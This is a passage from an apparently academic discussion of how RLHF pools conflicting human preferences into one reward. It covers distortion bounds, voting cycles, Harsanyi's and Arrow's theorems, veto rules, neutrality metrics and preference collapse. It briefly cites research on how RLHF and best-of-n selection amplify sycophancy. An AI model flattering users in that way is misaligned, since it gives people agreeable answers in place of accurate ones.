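The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable. If people often choose wrongly when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is, their errors give information about how strong their preferences are. That information is missing when people always choose what they like better, and Borda's distortion is then unbounded. At η = 4.6, which Gölz and colleagues consider a reasonable value, a game-based alternative to reward learning achieves a distortion of 2.34. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

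### When training must stay near the starting model

The KL penalty makes the pooled reward's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. A small version of their construction has three responses, with η = 4.6:

| | Utility to 95% | Utility to 5% | Average | Wins against C |
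|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

If C is 50 times as common among the candidates as A or B, most comparisons involving A or B are against C. B does slightly better than A in those because of its few devoted supporters, so the fit scores B above A, although most people prefer A. This does no harm if training can make C common, because C has the highest reward and the highest average. But if the starting model writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C, training within a tight KL limit can't make C common, though it can switch almost entirely to A or to B. It switches to B, which gives an average of 0.05, when switching to A would have given 0.19. With a larger η, a much smaller minority can produce the same reversal, and the ratio grows accordingly.

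The construction requires that annotators mostly compare responses the starting model hardly ever writes. That could happen if a developer reuses comparisons collected for another model, but many developers sample responses from the model they will train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when developers do this. Haghtalab and other co-authors returned to the subject in a 2026 paper subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which Halpern and colleagues cite.

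The bounds for the pooled reward also depend on how a developer pairs the responses, because they assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. If some pairs are more likely than they would be under independent draws, the pooled reward's distortion with a KL limit can be arbitrarily large at any η. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to rank language models and deliberately shows new and highly ranked ones more often.

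### From the worst case to ordinary data

A distortion bound concerns the loss for the worst-case population. It doesn't give the probability of such a population, or the average loss across the prompts users send. If people mostly agree, or if those who disagree feel about equally strongly, the pooled reward may lose very little.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. In the example with averages of 0.19 and 0.08, suppose the worst response were worth 0.5 to each person instead of 0, the best were still worth 1, and nobody's choices changed. The averages would become 0.59 and 0.54, and the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. Comparisons can't show whether the worst response is worth 0 or 0.5, because adding a constant to all of someone's utilities doesn't affect their choices.

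Shirali and colleagues tested a less extreme case by relabelling Anthropic's 2022 dataset with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the order of average utility, and a method that accounted for the three types ranked 93.9% correctly. Direct preference optimisation scored 67.4%, or 71.7% with the same correction. In this simulation, ignoring the differences between users lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, much less than the worst-case theory allows.

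They also estimated political groups' utilities from answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions, and tested whether a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda order. The order could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136 of these. These figures probably understate the problem, because the estimates treat everyone in a political group as having the same utilities. Both experiments assume a model of choice to obtain the utilities, so neither measures how much people really care.

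### Two answers from the same person

An and Du note that two-way choices can mix different groups' preferences so that nobody can later separate them. This problem has led researchers to look for richer feedback. One modest step is to ask each person twice and keep the two answers linked.

Asking people about the same pair twice isn't enough to distinguish the population where 20% favour A by 6 from its mirror image. In both populations, people would give the same answer both times in 62% of cases, assuming they didn't just remember their first choice. A third answer would start to separate the two, since people would choose A all three times in 24% of cases in the first population and 19% in its mirror image.

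A developer can learn much more from two comparisons of different pairs by assuming that utilities have a common structure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, represent each person by a list of weights on features of a response, such as detail or humour. They scale every list to the same length and assume that a developer can find pairs that differ in any chosen combination of features. Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person identifies average utility. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because fixing the lists' length rules out populations in which some people care more about everything.

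If each person makes only one comparison, the data still can't show how unequally utility is spread. Suppose half of a population loves detail, half dislikes it just as much, and nobody cares about humour. In another population the same is true of humour, and nobody cares about detail. In both populations, every pair that differs in both features splits people evenly, and every response has an average utility of zero. A developer who wants to avoid polarising responses should avoid very detailed ones in the first population and very funny ones in the second, but can only tell the two populations apart by linking several answers from the same person. People who choose the more detailed response on one pair will do so again only in the population that cares about detail.

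Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. A single graded comparison, in which people also say whether their preference is strong, is enough if "strong" means a gap above the same threshold for everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach a similar conclusion for people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

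Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct approximately for variation in people's utility gaps. Because σ flattens as gaps grow, this variation usually pulls the vote towards 50%. If the average gap is m and the variance is V, the win probability is roughly σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V, where σ″ measures the curvature of σ. A developer can estimate V from linked answers and correct for the pull. In simulations, this brought the trained policy closer to the one that maximises average utility. The correction doesn't help when the vote is exactly even, because σ has no curvature at zero and equal scores still fit the vote.

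If the developer knows which types of people exist and can ask one person of each type about every pair, it can calculate the average advantage of one response over another exactly. Suppose five people judge a pair, one who favours A by 6 and four who favour B by 0.51. Multiplying their individual odds shows that they are 53 times as likely to all choose A as to all choose B. The natural logarithm of 53 is 3.97, and dividing by five gives 0.79, the true average advantage of A. However, these five people all agree only about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a policy directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement. To use all the data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards.

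### Best of three, response times and ratings

Asking people to pick the best of three responses shows which responses appeal to the same people. In the earlier pet example, every pairwise vote tied, but a three-way vote shows that "cat" and "feline" have the same supporters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) uses this kind of information to identify how utilities for different responses vary together. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as essentially complete identification, given suitable assumptions about how utilities are distributed. The strength of preference comes from those assumptions, because if people pick their favourite, doubling one person's utilities changes none of their choices, however many responses they see.

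A developer can also record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's impression of the two responses varies randomly but drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the utility gap. The person chooses when the impression reaches a boundary, b or −b. Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 2b.

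Larger gaps lead to faster decisions. With b = 0.5, someone with a gap of 6 takes on average a third as long as someone who is indifferent. In the population where 20% favour A by 6, the quickest answers are therefore mostly for A, while in the mirror-image population they are mostly for B. Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is large for quick answers and close to zero for very slow ones. They prove that the average of these products converges to the average utility gap, even when each anonymous person answers only once. The developer can infer b from the distribution of very fast answers. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1.

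They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the estimates, then tried to recover the average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the result's similarity to that average was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The improvement is consistent but small, and the task had only two features. Response times also include reading time, and two long responses about grief take longer to read than two sums of money. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet check the method on them.

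Ratings seem the most direct solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the average utility even when the data don't record who gave each rating. In the grant example, the low-income students' large gain would count in full. But the average is only as accurate as the reports, and anyone who wants more influence on it can give their favourite the highest rating and everything else the lowest.

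As a compromise, many datasets ask whether the chosen response is slightly or much better. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested losses that require a wider score gap for stronger preferences or give those comparisons more weight. The labels don't determine how much more weight is right, and the choice can change which response wins. Suppose every low-income student marks the grant response "much better" and every high-income student marks the other "slightly better". If "much better" counts three times as much, the grant response loses by 0.8 to 0.6. If it counts five times as much, the grant response wins by 1.0 to 0.8.

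The answer options also affect what developers can learn about strength of preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people or arises because people had to choose when they would have given an answer such as "no preference". Allowing a tie helps separate weak preferences from strong ones, but people may differ in how small a preference has to be before they call it a tie.

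### Putting different people on one scale

All these methods assume something about how one person's utilities compare with another's. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same range and the same η, and Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same length. Averaging ratings assumes that a 7 means the same thing from everyone. Echenique and colleagues assume a shared boundary, so that a quick answer indicates the same strength of preference in everyone. Someone with a gap of 2 who is twice as cautious as the others would take about two and a half times as long to decide, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preference.

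Collecting more data from each person doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because a developer can't separate a person's utility from their choice sharpness using choices alone. The developer could ask two people a million questions, know who gave each answer, and still not know which of them cares more.

The assumption can decide which response wins. If the developer gives everyone the same range of utility over the two responses about college, each student's preference counts as 1, and the response that mentions the grant loses by 80 to 20. Suppose the developer instead sets the range over a wider list that includes a response with a wrong application deadline, which everyone would hate. Mentioning the grant might then be worth half of the range to a low-income student, and leaving it out might be worth a twentieth of the range to a high-income student. Averaged over all students,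 mentioning the grant now wins by 0.10 to 0.04.

Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which shows that averaging utilities is defensible once some comparison between people is allowed. An average requires only that a gain of one unit means the same for everyone. A rule that favours whoever is worst off also requires a common zero, since adding 5 to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices but can change who is worst off. For this reason, Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons can support only weighted averages. Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic that two comparisons per person would let a developer pursue any measure of welfare, but the models they describe make additional assumptions about the scale. Shirali and colleagues add that how to aggregate is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give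 disadvantaged people more weight.

The grant example is persuasive because readers already know, from outside the comparisons, that being able to pay for college matters more than skipping an irrelevant paragraph. A developer could look for similar evidence, for instance by checking whether students who read about the grant apply for it, but would then be judging what is good for the students as well as what they prefer.

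## Whether one number can represent conflicting ethical views

Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Response A argues for legalisation, with safeguards. Response B sets out the main arguments on both sides and gives no verdict. Response C argues against legalisation. A pooled reward gives each response one score. People who argue about whether it can do this properly often have different claims in mind. The most modest claim is that scores can rank responses in order to train the model what to write. A more ambitious claim is that scores can summarise what a population thinks. Some people also expect the scores to preserve the reasons behind those views.

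### Any behaviour can be written as a score

The simplest argument for a single score is that a model will favour some responses over others, whether or not anyone thinks they can be compared. It has to reply to an ethical question somehow, and a refusal is also a reply. Since some ordering exists anyway, a developer might as well make it explicit.

The mathematics supports this argument. Reversing the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives a reward for any policy that can write the same responses as the starting model:

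r = (1/β) × ln(final probability / starting probability).

Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, and a developer wants B 60% of the time and the others 20% each. At β = 1, a reward that scores B higher than the others by ln 3, or about 1.1, produces exactly these percentages. A reward could produce percentages chosen at random just as well. A score can always represent what a model does on a prompt, but this is no evidence that the score represents anyone's views.

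Engineers often use single scores without claiming that the scores represent conflicting ethical views. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes research on how far a donated liver should travel. One possible rule scores patients by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital, and the resulting ranking determines who is offered the liver. The researchers simulated hundreds of such rules and recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each. They left policymakers to choose the rule, including the size of the distance penalty.

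### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

The claim that a score can summarise a population needs more support. Lambert traces the use of a scalar reward to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns one person choosing between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities. If the person's preferences are complete (they can rank any two lotteries or call them equal) and transitive, and also satisfy continuity and independence, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Lambert thinks annotators meet essentially none of these conditions, because their preferences change over time, depend on framing and combine many qualities.

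In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended the idea to groups. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) lists the premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too, and treat everyone alike.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society must then rank lotteries by the sum of people's utilities, or by a weighted sum if we drop the premise of equal treatment. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have proved the theorem correctly.

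To illustrate the theorem, suppose a supporter of assisted dying values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and an opponent values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Both people are indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, so society must be too. B's social value is therefore halfway between A's and C's. Because society treats the two people alike, A and C have the same social value, so B has that value as well.

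Many people would reject that conclusion, perhaps because they think tossing a coin is at least fairer than always writing A, since it gives both sides a chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites it as part of a long debate about the theorem and fairness. Anyone who accepts the objection has to give up the premise that society's preferences satisfy the independence condition.

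Unanimous agreement can also rest on a mistake about the facts. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the theorem requires everyone to share the same factual beliefs. Suppose the supporter and the opponent both favour a response that calls for a referendum. Each would gain 10 if their side won and lose 12 if it lost, and each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects to gain 7.8. But one of them must lose, which will leave them 2 worse off in total. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the likely result.

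Harsanyi's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, and a policy trained with RLHF is a lottery over responses. But annotators compare fixed responses, and someone's ranking of A, B and C doesn't show whether they prefer B to a coin toss between A and C.

Harsanyi's theorem is probably the best argument for using one number, but even if every premise held, it would justify a sum of utilities, which is not what RLHF usually produces. The Pell Grant example showed that a pooled reward doesn't reliably follow that sum. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts that linear rewards can even violate unanimity.

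### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a population consists of three equal groups:

| Ranking | Why someone might hold it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Supports legalisation, and would settle for a balanced answer |
| B, C, A | Wants balance, and otherwise prefers caution |
| C, A, B | Opposes legalisation, but thinks dodging the question is worse than taking the wrong side |

Two-thirds of a population can prefer response A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle.

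Here each response has a Borda score of 0.5, so the fitted scores are all equal. Training then leaves the starting model's mix of the three responses unchanged. If that model nearly always wrote B, the trained model will too, even though two-thirds of the population prefer A to B.

Defenders of scalar rewards can rightly reply that the cycle is a problem for anyone who has to pick a response. Whichever one the developer picks, two-thirds of people would prefer another, and no other representation would change that. But the score also hides the problem. Equal scores could also mean that people are indifferent, and a slight shift in opinion produces a ranking that looks ordinary. If the groups make up 36%, 32% and 32% of the population, A gets the highest score. At β = 5, a policy that initially wrote each response equally often now writes A 43% of the time and C 25%, although 64% of people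 prefer C to A.

When majorities form a cycle, the voting rule can determine which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. The Borda rule puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A developer who fits a reward to the pooled comparisons also chooses C, probably without noticing. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, and so puts B first.

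It's hard to say how often this matters. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, with at least three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, but their model draws each annotator's ranking at random and gives every possible ranking some chance. That is a strong assumption. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, so even if one ranking were a thousand times as likely as each of the others, fewer than 0.3% of annotators would hold it. Real opinions on assisted dying cluster much more than that. The earlier measurements from Chatbot Arena votes and a reward-model benchmark also showed only small signs of cycles.

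Cycles can't arise if the responses lie along a line from support to opposition and everyone prefers responses nearer to their own position. The third group breaks this pattern by ranking the middle response last. Cycles may therefore be more likely on prompts where people disagree both about which position is right and about whether the model should take one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

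Critics of scalar rewards often cite the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. Conitzer and colleagues list the conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
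- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all four are dictatorships, in which society adopts every strict preference of one particular person.

This result applies to rules that must handle every possible population, and it means that any acceptable rule has to break a condition somewhere. It doesn't show that a given panel's views are impossible to summarise. If nearly everyone on the panel agrees, those views may be easy to summarise. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that the third condition, independence, has to be weakened. Borda weakens it, which is why removing the refusal from the list changed the order of the two satirical speeches.

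Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a weaker condition that Borda meets. The condition lets society's choice between two options depend on both how each person ranks them and how many other options that person places between them. That number roughly indicates how strongly someone prefers one option to the other, but it also depends on which responses the developer happened to include.

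If the rule can use comparable utilities, the impossibility disappears. Suppose the three groups in the cycle have these utilities:

| Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Majority preferences still form a cycle, but average utilities can't, and B has the highest average. Averaging also respects unanimity, has no dictator, and orders A and B using only people's utilities for A and B. Arrow's proof doesn't apply because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. If the first group valued B at 1 instead of 9, everyone's ranking would stay the same, but B's average would fall to 4.3 and B would come last.

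People's comparisons of AI responses don't show whether one person's unit of utility equals another's. Arrow's theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on rankings alone, but it does little to rule out using a single number.

### Values without a common measure

Averaging assumes that each person has a utility for every response. Some philosophers argue that even one person's values don't fit on a single scale. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang uses the case to define incommensurability, in which neither option is better than the other and the two aren't equally good.

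The usual way to tell incommensurable options from equal ones is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose the student could contribute a little more to the war than he first thought. If the options had been equal, joining would now be better. If he remains as torn as before, they weren't equal. Joseph Raz treated this result as the mark of incommensurability, and thought that reason leaves such choices open. Ruth Chang argues instead that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option. A scalar reward can't represent either account, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

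Forced comparisons turn this gap into a ranking. Suppose a user in the student's position asks for advice, and annotators compare a case for joining (J), a slightly better-written version of it (J+), and a case for staying home (H). They prefer J+ to J 99% of the time but split evenly between H and each of the others. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts J+ about 0.74 above H, and H about 0.74 above J. It therefore predicts that J+ beats H 68% of the time and that H beats J 68% of the time, although annotators split evenly on both pairs. The earlier spelling-mistake example had the same pattern, which was explained by correlated noise. So comparisons alone can't show whether annotators find the options incommensurable or their judgements just contain correlated noise.

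Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if he is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Written principles have the same problem, because someone has to weigh them against each other when applying them to a case.

Options that involve very different values can still be comparable because, as Wang emphasises, incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the values behind them. Nobody finds it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, for example. Tan and colleagues, who are critical of scalar rewards in general, accept them for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. A minority of philosophers also think that hard choices only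 seem incommensurable because we don't know which option is better, in which case a true scale does exist.

A language model's reward scores pieces of text, not the choices the text is about. Someone who finds joining and staying incommensurable may still be sure that the best response helps the student think and admits that there may be no right answer. Tan and colleagues describe a good assistant in similar terms. Incommensurable values are a bigger problem when the model has to act on someone's behalf, because it then can't leave the choice to them.

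### Refusals that should not be outvoted

Suppose a user asks for the home address of a doctor who performs abortions. Publishing it would badly harm the doctor, who loses, say, 1,000 units of utility, and mildly please some people, who each gain 0.1. Averaging utilities favours publishing if more than 10,000 people are pleased. Most people would say that the number of people pleased is irrelevant, because the doctor has a right that mild preferences can't outweigh.

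A single number can represent the outcome of a veto, even though averaging can't produce it. The developer could subtract 100 from the score of every response that reveals the address, which would put them below every refusal. The veto wouldn't be absolute, because a finite penalty never reduces a response's probability to zero. At β = 1, a penalty of 3 cuts the response's odds relative to a refusal by a factor of about 20, and a penalty of 10 cuts them by a factor of about 22,000. For a strict prohibition, the developer needs a separate rule that blocks the response whatever its score.

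Someone still has to decide which objections count as vetoes. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong and colleagues propose letting groups block responses in proportion to their size. Under their basic rule, a group with a share s of the population can block a response if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. With 100 people and four responses, 26 people can block a response if they all find it unacceptable and rank it last.

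This rule protects minorities but can let through responses that few people accept. On 52 of 319 prompts in OpenAI's CoVal data, it admitted a response that fewer than half the participants accepted. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version that compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the response. In the same example, 21 people can block a response that everyone else accepts. A majority that finds a response unacceptable can always block it, even if its members agree on nothing else.

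They also tested a rule that admits a response if its average utility is higher than people's average threshold for acceptance. On this dataset, the rule admitted a response that a minority should have been able to block on 12 of the 319 prompts, compared with 50 for a simple majority of acceptances. But the utilities came from rankings of four responses, so a strong objection couldn't count for much more than a mild one.

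A group's power to block also depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose a developer adds four responses that the group of 26 likes even less. The group would then prefer only three of the eight options to the one it wants to block, so it would need 63 members under the basic rule. A rule based on numbers also captures rights poorly. The doctor is one person and may not be on the panel, while a group of 26 could use the rule to block a respectful answer about same-sex parents. Dong and colleagues' proposal is better suited to deciding which responses a divided public can tolerate. Developers could then use a score to choose among the responses that nobody has blocked.

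Rights can also conflict with unanimity. The Stanford chapter gives Amartya Sen's example of two people and a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then Prude to read it, and lastly Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then Lewd to read it, and lastly nobody to read it. If each has the final say over their own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". This is another cycle, so no set of scores can respect both people's rights and their unanimous preference.

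Prude and Lewd both have what the chapter calls nosy preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people. One solution is to ignore these preferences when a choice affects only the person making it. But an annotator who rejects an explicit story may not want to read it themselves, or may think nobody should be able to, and a comparison records the same choice in both cases.

### Judgements, tastes and reasons

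Developers usually ask annotators which response is more helpful or less harmful. Tan and colleagues argue that most annotators answer by judging how well each response meets that standard, rather than by reporting their tastes. Tan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, like judging whether something is a good knife.

They distinguish such judgements from preferences about one's own welfare and from views about what is best all things considered. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Averaging their answers would be a reasonable way to measure enjoyment. But the same users might also think that authors should be able to refuse. A developer would be wrong to treat the answers about enjoyment as a verdict on what the model should do, because the users weren't asked about that.

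A developer's response to a 60/40 split should depend on why people disagree. If some people like jokes in their answers and others don't, the model can joke only with those who do. If they disagree about whether a paragraph is toxic, the developer may want to give more weight to people who know more about the harm. Tan and colleagues warn that a majority of annotators may fail to notice some forms of discrimination. Neither approach works well for assisted dying. Someone who opposes the practice because they think it endangers disabled people won't be satisfied if the model argues against it to opponents and for it to everyone else.

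People can also favour the same response for incompatible reasons. Hitzig and colleagues published participants' criteria for responses to a CoVal prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One criterion was that the response should give arguments on both sides so that users could reach their own conclusion. Another was that it should stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence". A third was that it should detail the positives and negatives so that it could come to a conclusion. Someone holding any of these views could rank a careful, balanced answer first today. If overwhelming evidence appeared, someone with the first view would still want balance, while someone with the second would want a verdict.

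The scores can't show that this agreement is conditional. A reward model might pick up some of the reasons indirectly, because it scores text and can learn that people like evidence or dislike lectures. But two sets of reasons that produce the same comparisons also produce the same reward, so the data don't determine which set its scores will reflect on new prompts.

Any summary leaves something out, so that alone is not a fair reason to reject scalar rewards. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three steps: people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh the standards against each other where they can, and then choose. A number could record the last step well, as long as developers also keep a record of the earlier ones.

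### Whether a balanced response takes a side

If supporters and opponents of assisted dying both accept Response B, the developer may not have to decide who is right.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, turns this idea into a measurable standard called maximum equal approval. People approve of an answer if they say it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer on a controversial topic is the one with the highest approval that is equal, as a percentage, on each side. Stray rejects the alternative of training models to have no effect on people's opinions. Such a model would have to hide good arguments, because they might change someone's mind.

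The standard can choose a different response from a pooled score. Suppose 70% of the population supports assisted dying, and a developer tests two balanced drafts:

| | Supporters who find it fair | Opponents who find it fair | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 85% | 70% | 80.5% |
| Draft 2 | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Draft 1 scores higher on overall approval, but draft 2 scores higher on maximum equal approval. The proposal still gives each response a single number, but the developer has to know which side each person is on to calculate it.

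Stray states the rule in two ways that can conflict. One requires equal percentages, and the other requires the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. A third draft that 90% of supporters and 75% of opponents find fair would win under the second wording, but draft 2 would still win under the first, even though fewer people on each side find it fair. The second wording seems better, since it is hard to see who benefits from equality here.

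The X platform's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, uses a related idea. As Stanford describes it, the system models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, and how well the note's political slant matches the rater's. It publishes notes whose estimated quality is high enough. Suppose 80% of raters are on the left. If they all rate a partisan note +1 and everyone else rates it −1, its average is 0.6, the same as a note that everyone rates 0.6. The model can attribute the first note's ratings to slant and estimate its quality as 0, while estimating the second's as 0.6. So one number can measure agreement across political divides if the model accounts for who gave each rating.

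Both methods work by changing the question. People who disagree about assisted dying can still agree on whether an answer describes their view fairly. For many political questions, that agreement may be all a developer needs, but reaching it requires several decisions on which people also disagree.

Someone has to define the sides. Some people oppose assisted dying on religious grounds and others because they fear for disabled people. If these two groups are equally large, draft 2's 72% among opponents could be the average of 90% in one and 54% in the other. Counting them as separate sides would lower the draft's worst result from 72% to 54%, and another draft might then win.

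Someone also has to decide which topics deserve balance. One CoVal prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Overall, participants wanted the response to state a clear moral objection in a neutral, non-judgemental tone, and didn't want it to give a fair summary of the manager's side. Stray offers maximum equal approval as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge, and acknowledges that it won't always give an ideal result.

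Finally, some people object to balanced responses. Someone who believes that abortion is killing may feel that presenting this as one view among several already concedes too much, and someone who regards abortion as ordinary healthcare may feel the same about mentioning moral objections at all. Response B is neutral on whether assisted dying is right, but leaving the decision to the reader is still a position on how a model should treat the question. It suits people who think such decisions belong to the individual better than people who think they don't.

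This matters more when users ask for help than when they ask for opinions. If someone asks where to get abortion pills, the model can mention that people disagree about abortion, but it still has to either give the information or withhold it. There may be no response that both sides consider fair.

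## Methods that keep more than one view

In the satirical speech example, 60% of people prefer the biting speech (A) to the gentle one (B), but the pooled reward scores B higher by 0.31. If a developer starts with a model that writes both equally often and trains it with β = 10, the trained model writes B about 21 times as often as A, so A appears less than 5% of the time. Training multiplies B's odds by e^(β × gap), so even a small gap has a large effect when β is large. The factor is 1.4 at β = 1, 4.6 at β = 5 and about 440 at β = 20.

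### How a small lead takes over

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A perfectly accurate reward scores the first only 0.04 higher. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward always writes the first response. With a penalty, and a starting model equally likely to write either response, the optimal policy writes the first 60% of the time at β = 10 and 98% of the time at β = 100.

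Collapse can happen without training, because many systems draft several responses and return the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that this selection also amplifies whatever is common among high-reward responses. If a model writes the biting speech, the gentle speech and the refusal equally often, and the gentle speech has the highest reward, keeping the best of eight drafts gives users the gentle speech 96% of the time. They would get it just as often if its reward were only 0.001 higher than the next best, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

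A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using questions about everyday decisions that each had two reasonable answers. In one set, one answer put individual autonomy first and the other put the group first. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side. Under the simplest method, which imitates the chosen answers, the models soon picked that side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training.

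With more training, the models also got worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to, and weakening the KL penalty made this worse. They failed mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested perspective, and seldom because they recognised that answer and declined to give it. Further training only on recognising the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. The main experiments used entirely one-sided labels, which are rare in real preference data, so they show what strong training pressure can do rather than what has happened to any commercial model.

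### Limiting the collapse

A developer can lower β, but the KL penalty preserves bad responses along with minority ones. At β = 1, the model in the speech example still refuses 11% of the time, although nobody ranks the refusal first.

Research on tasks with right answers has found a similar trade-off. In planning problems, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the variety of outputs keeps falling without a KL penalty. The penalty preserves some variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but it lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty kept more kinds of solution in a small model but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes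 the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself, and proposes a correction based on the inverse of each outcome's probability.

The KL penalty also passes on the starting model's bias toward some responses. If people split evenly between two responses but the starting model writes one of them 90% of the time, the trained model does too. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to minus the logarithm of the response's probability. The best policy then writes each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, whatever the starting model did. With only two responses, it writes each one as often as the reward predicts people would prefer it.

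For language models, they applied the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language, since most possible strings of words are gibberish. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model's choices and the shares implied by the reward. Their method lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

However, the method matches the reward, which may misrepresent people's preferences. With the pooled scores for the three speeches, the method produces the same mix as β = 1 with equal starting probabilities, so the speech that 60% of the population ranks first appears only 38% of the time.

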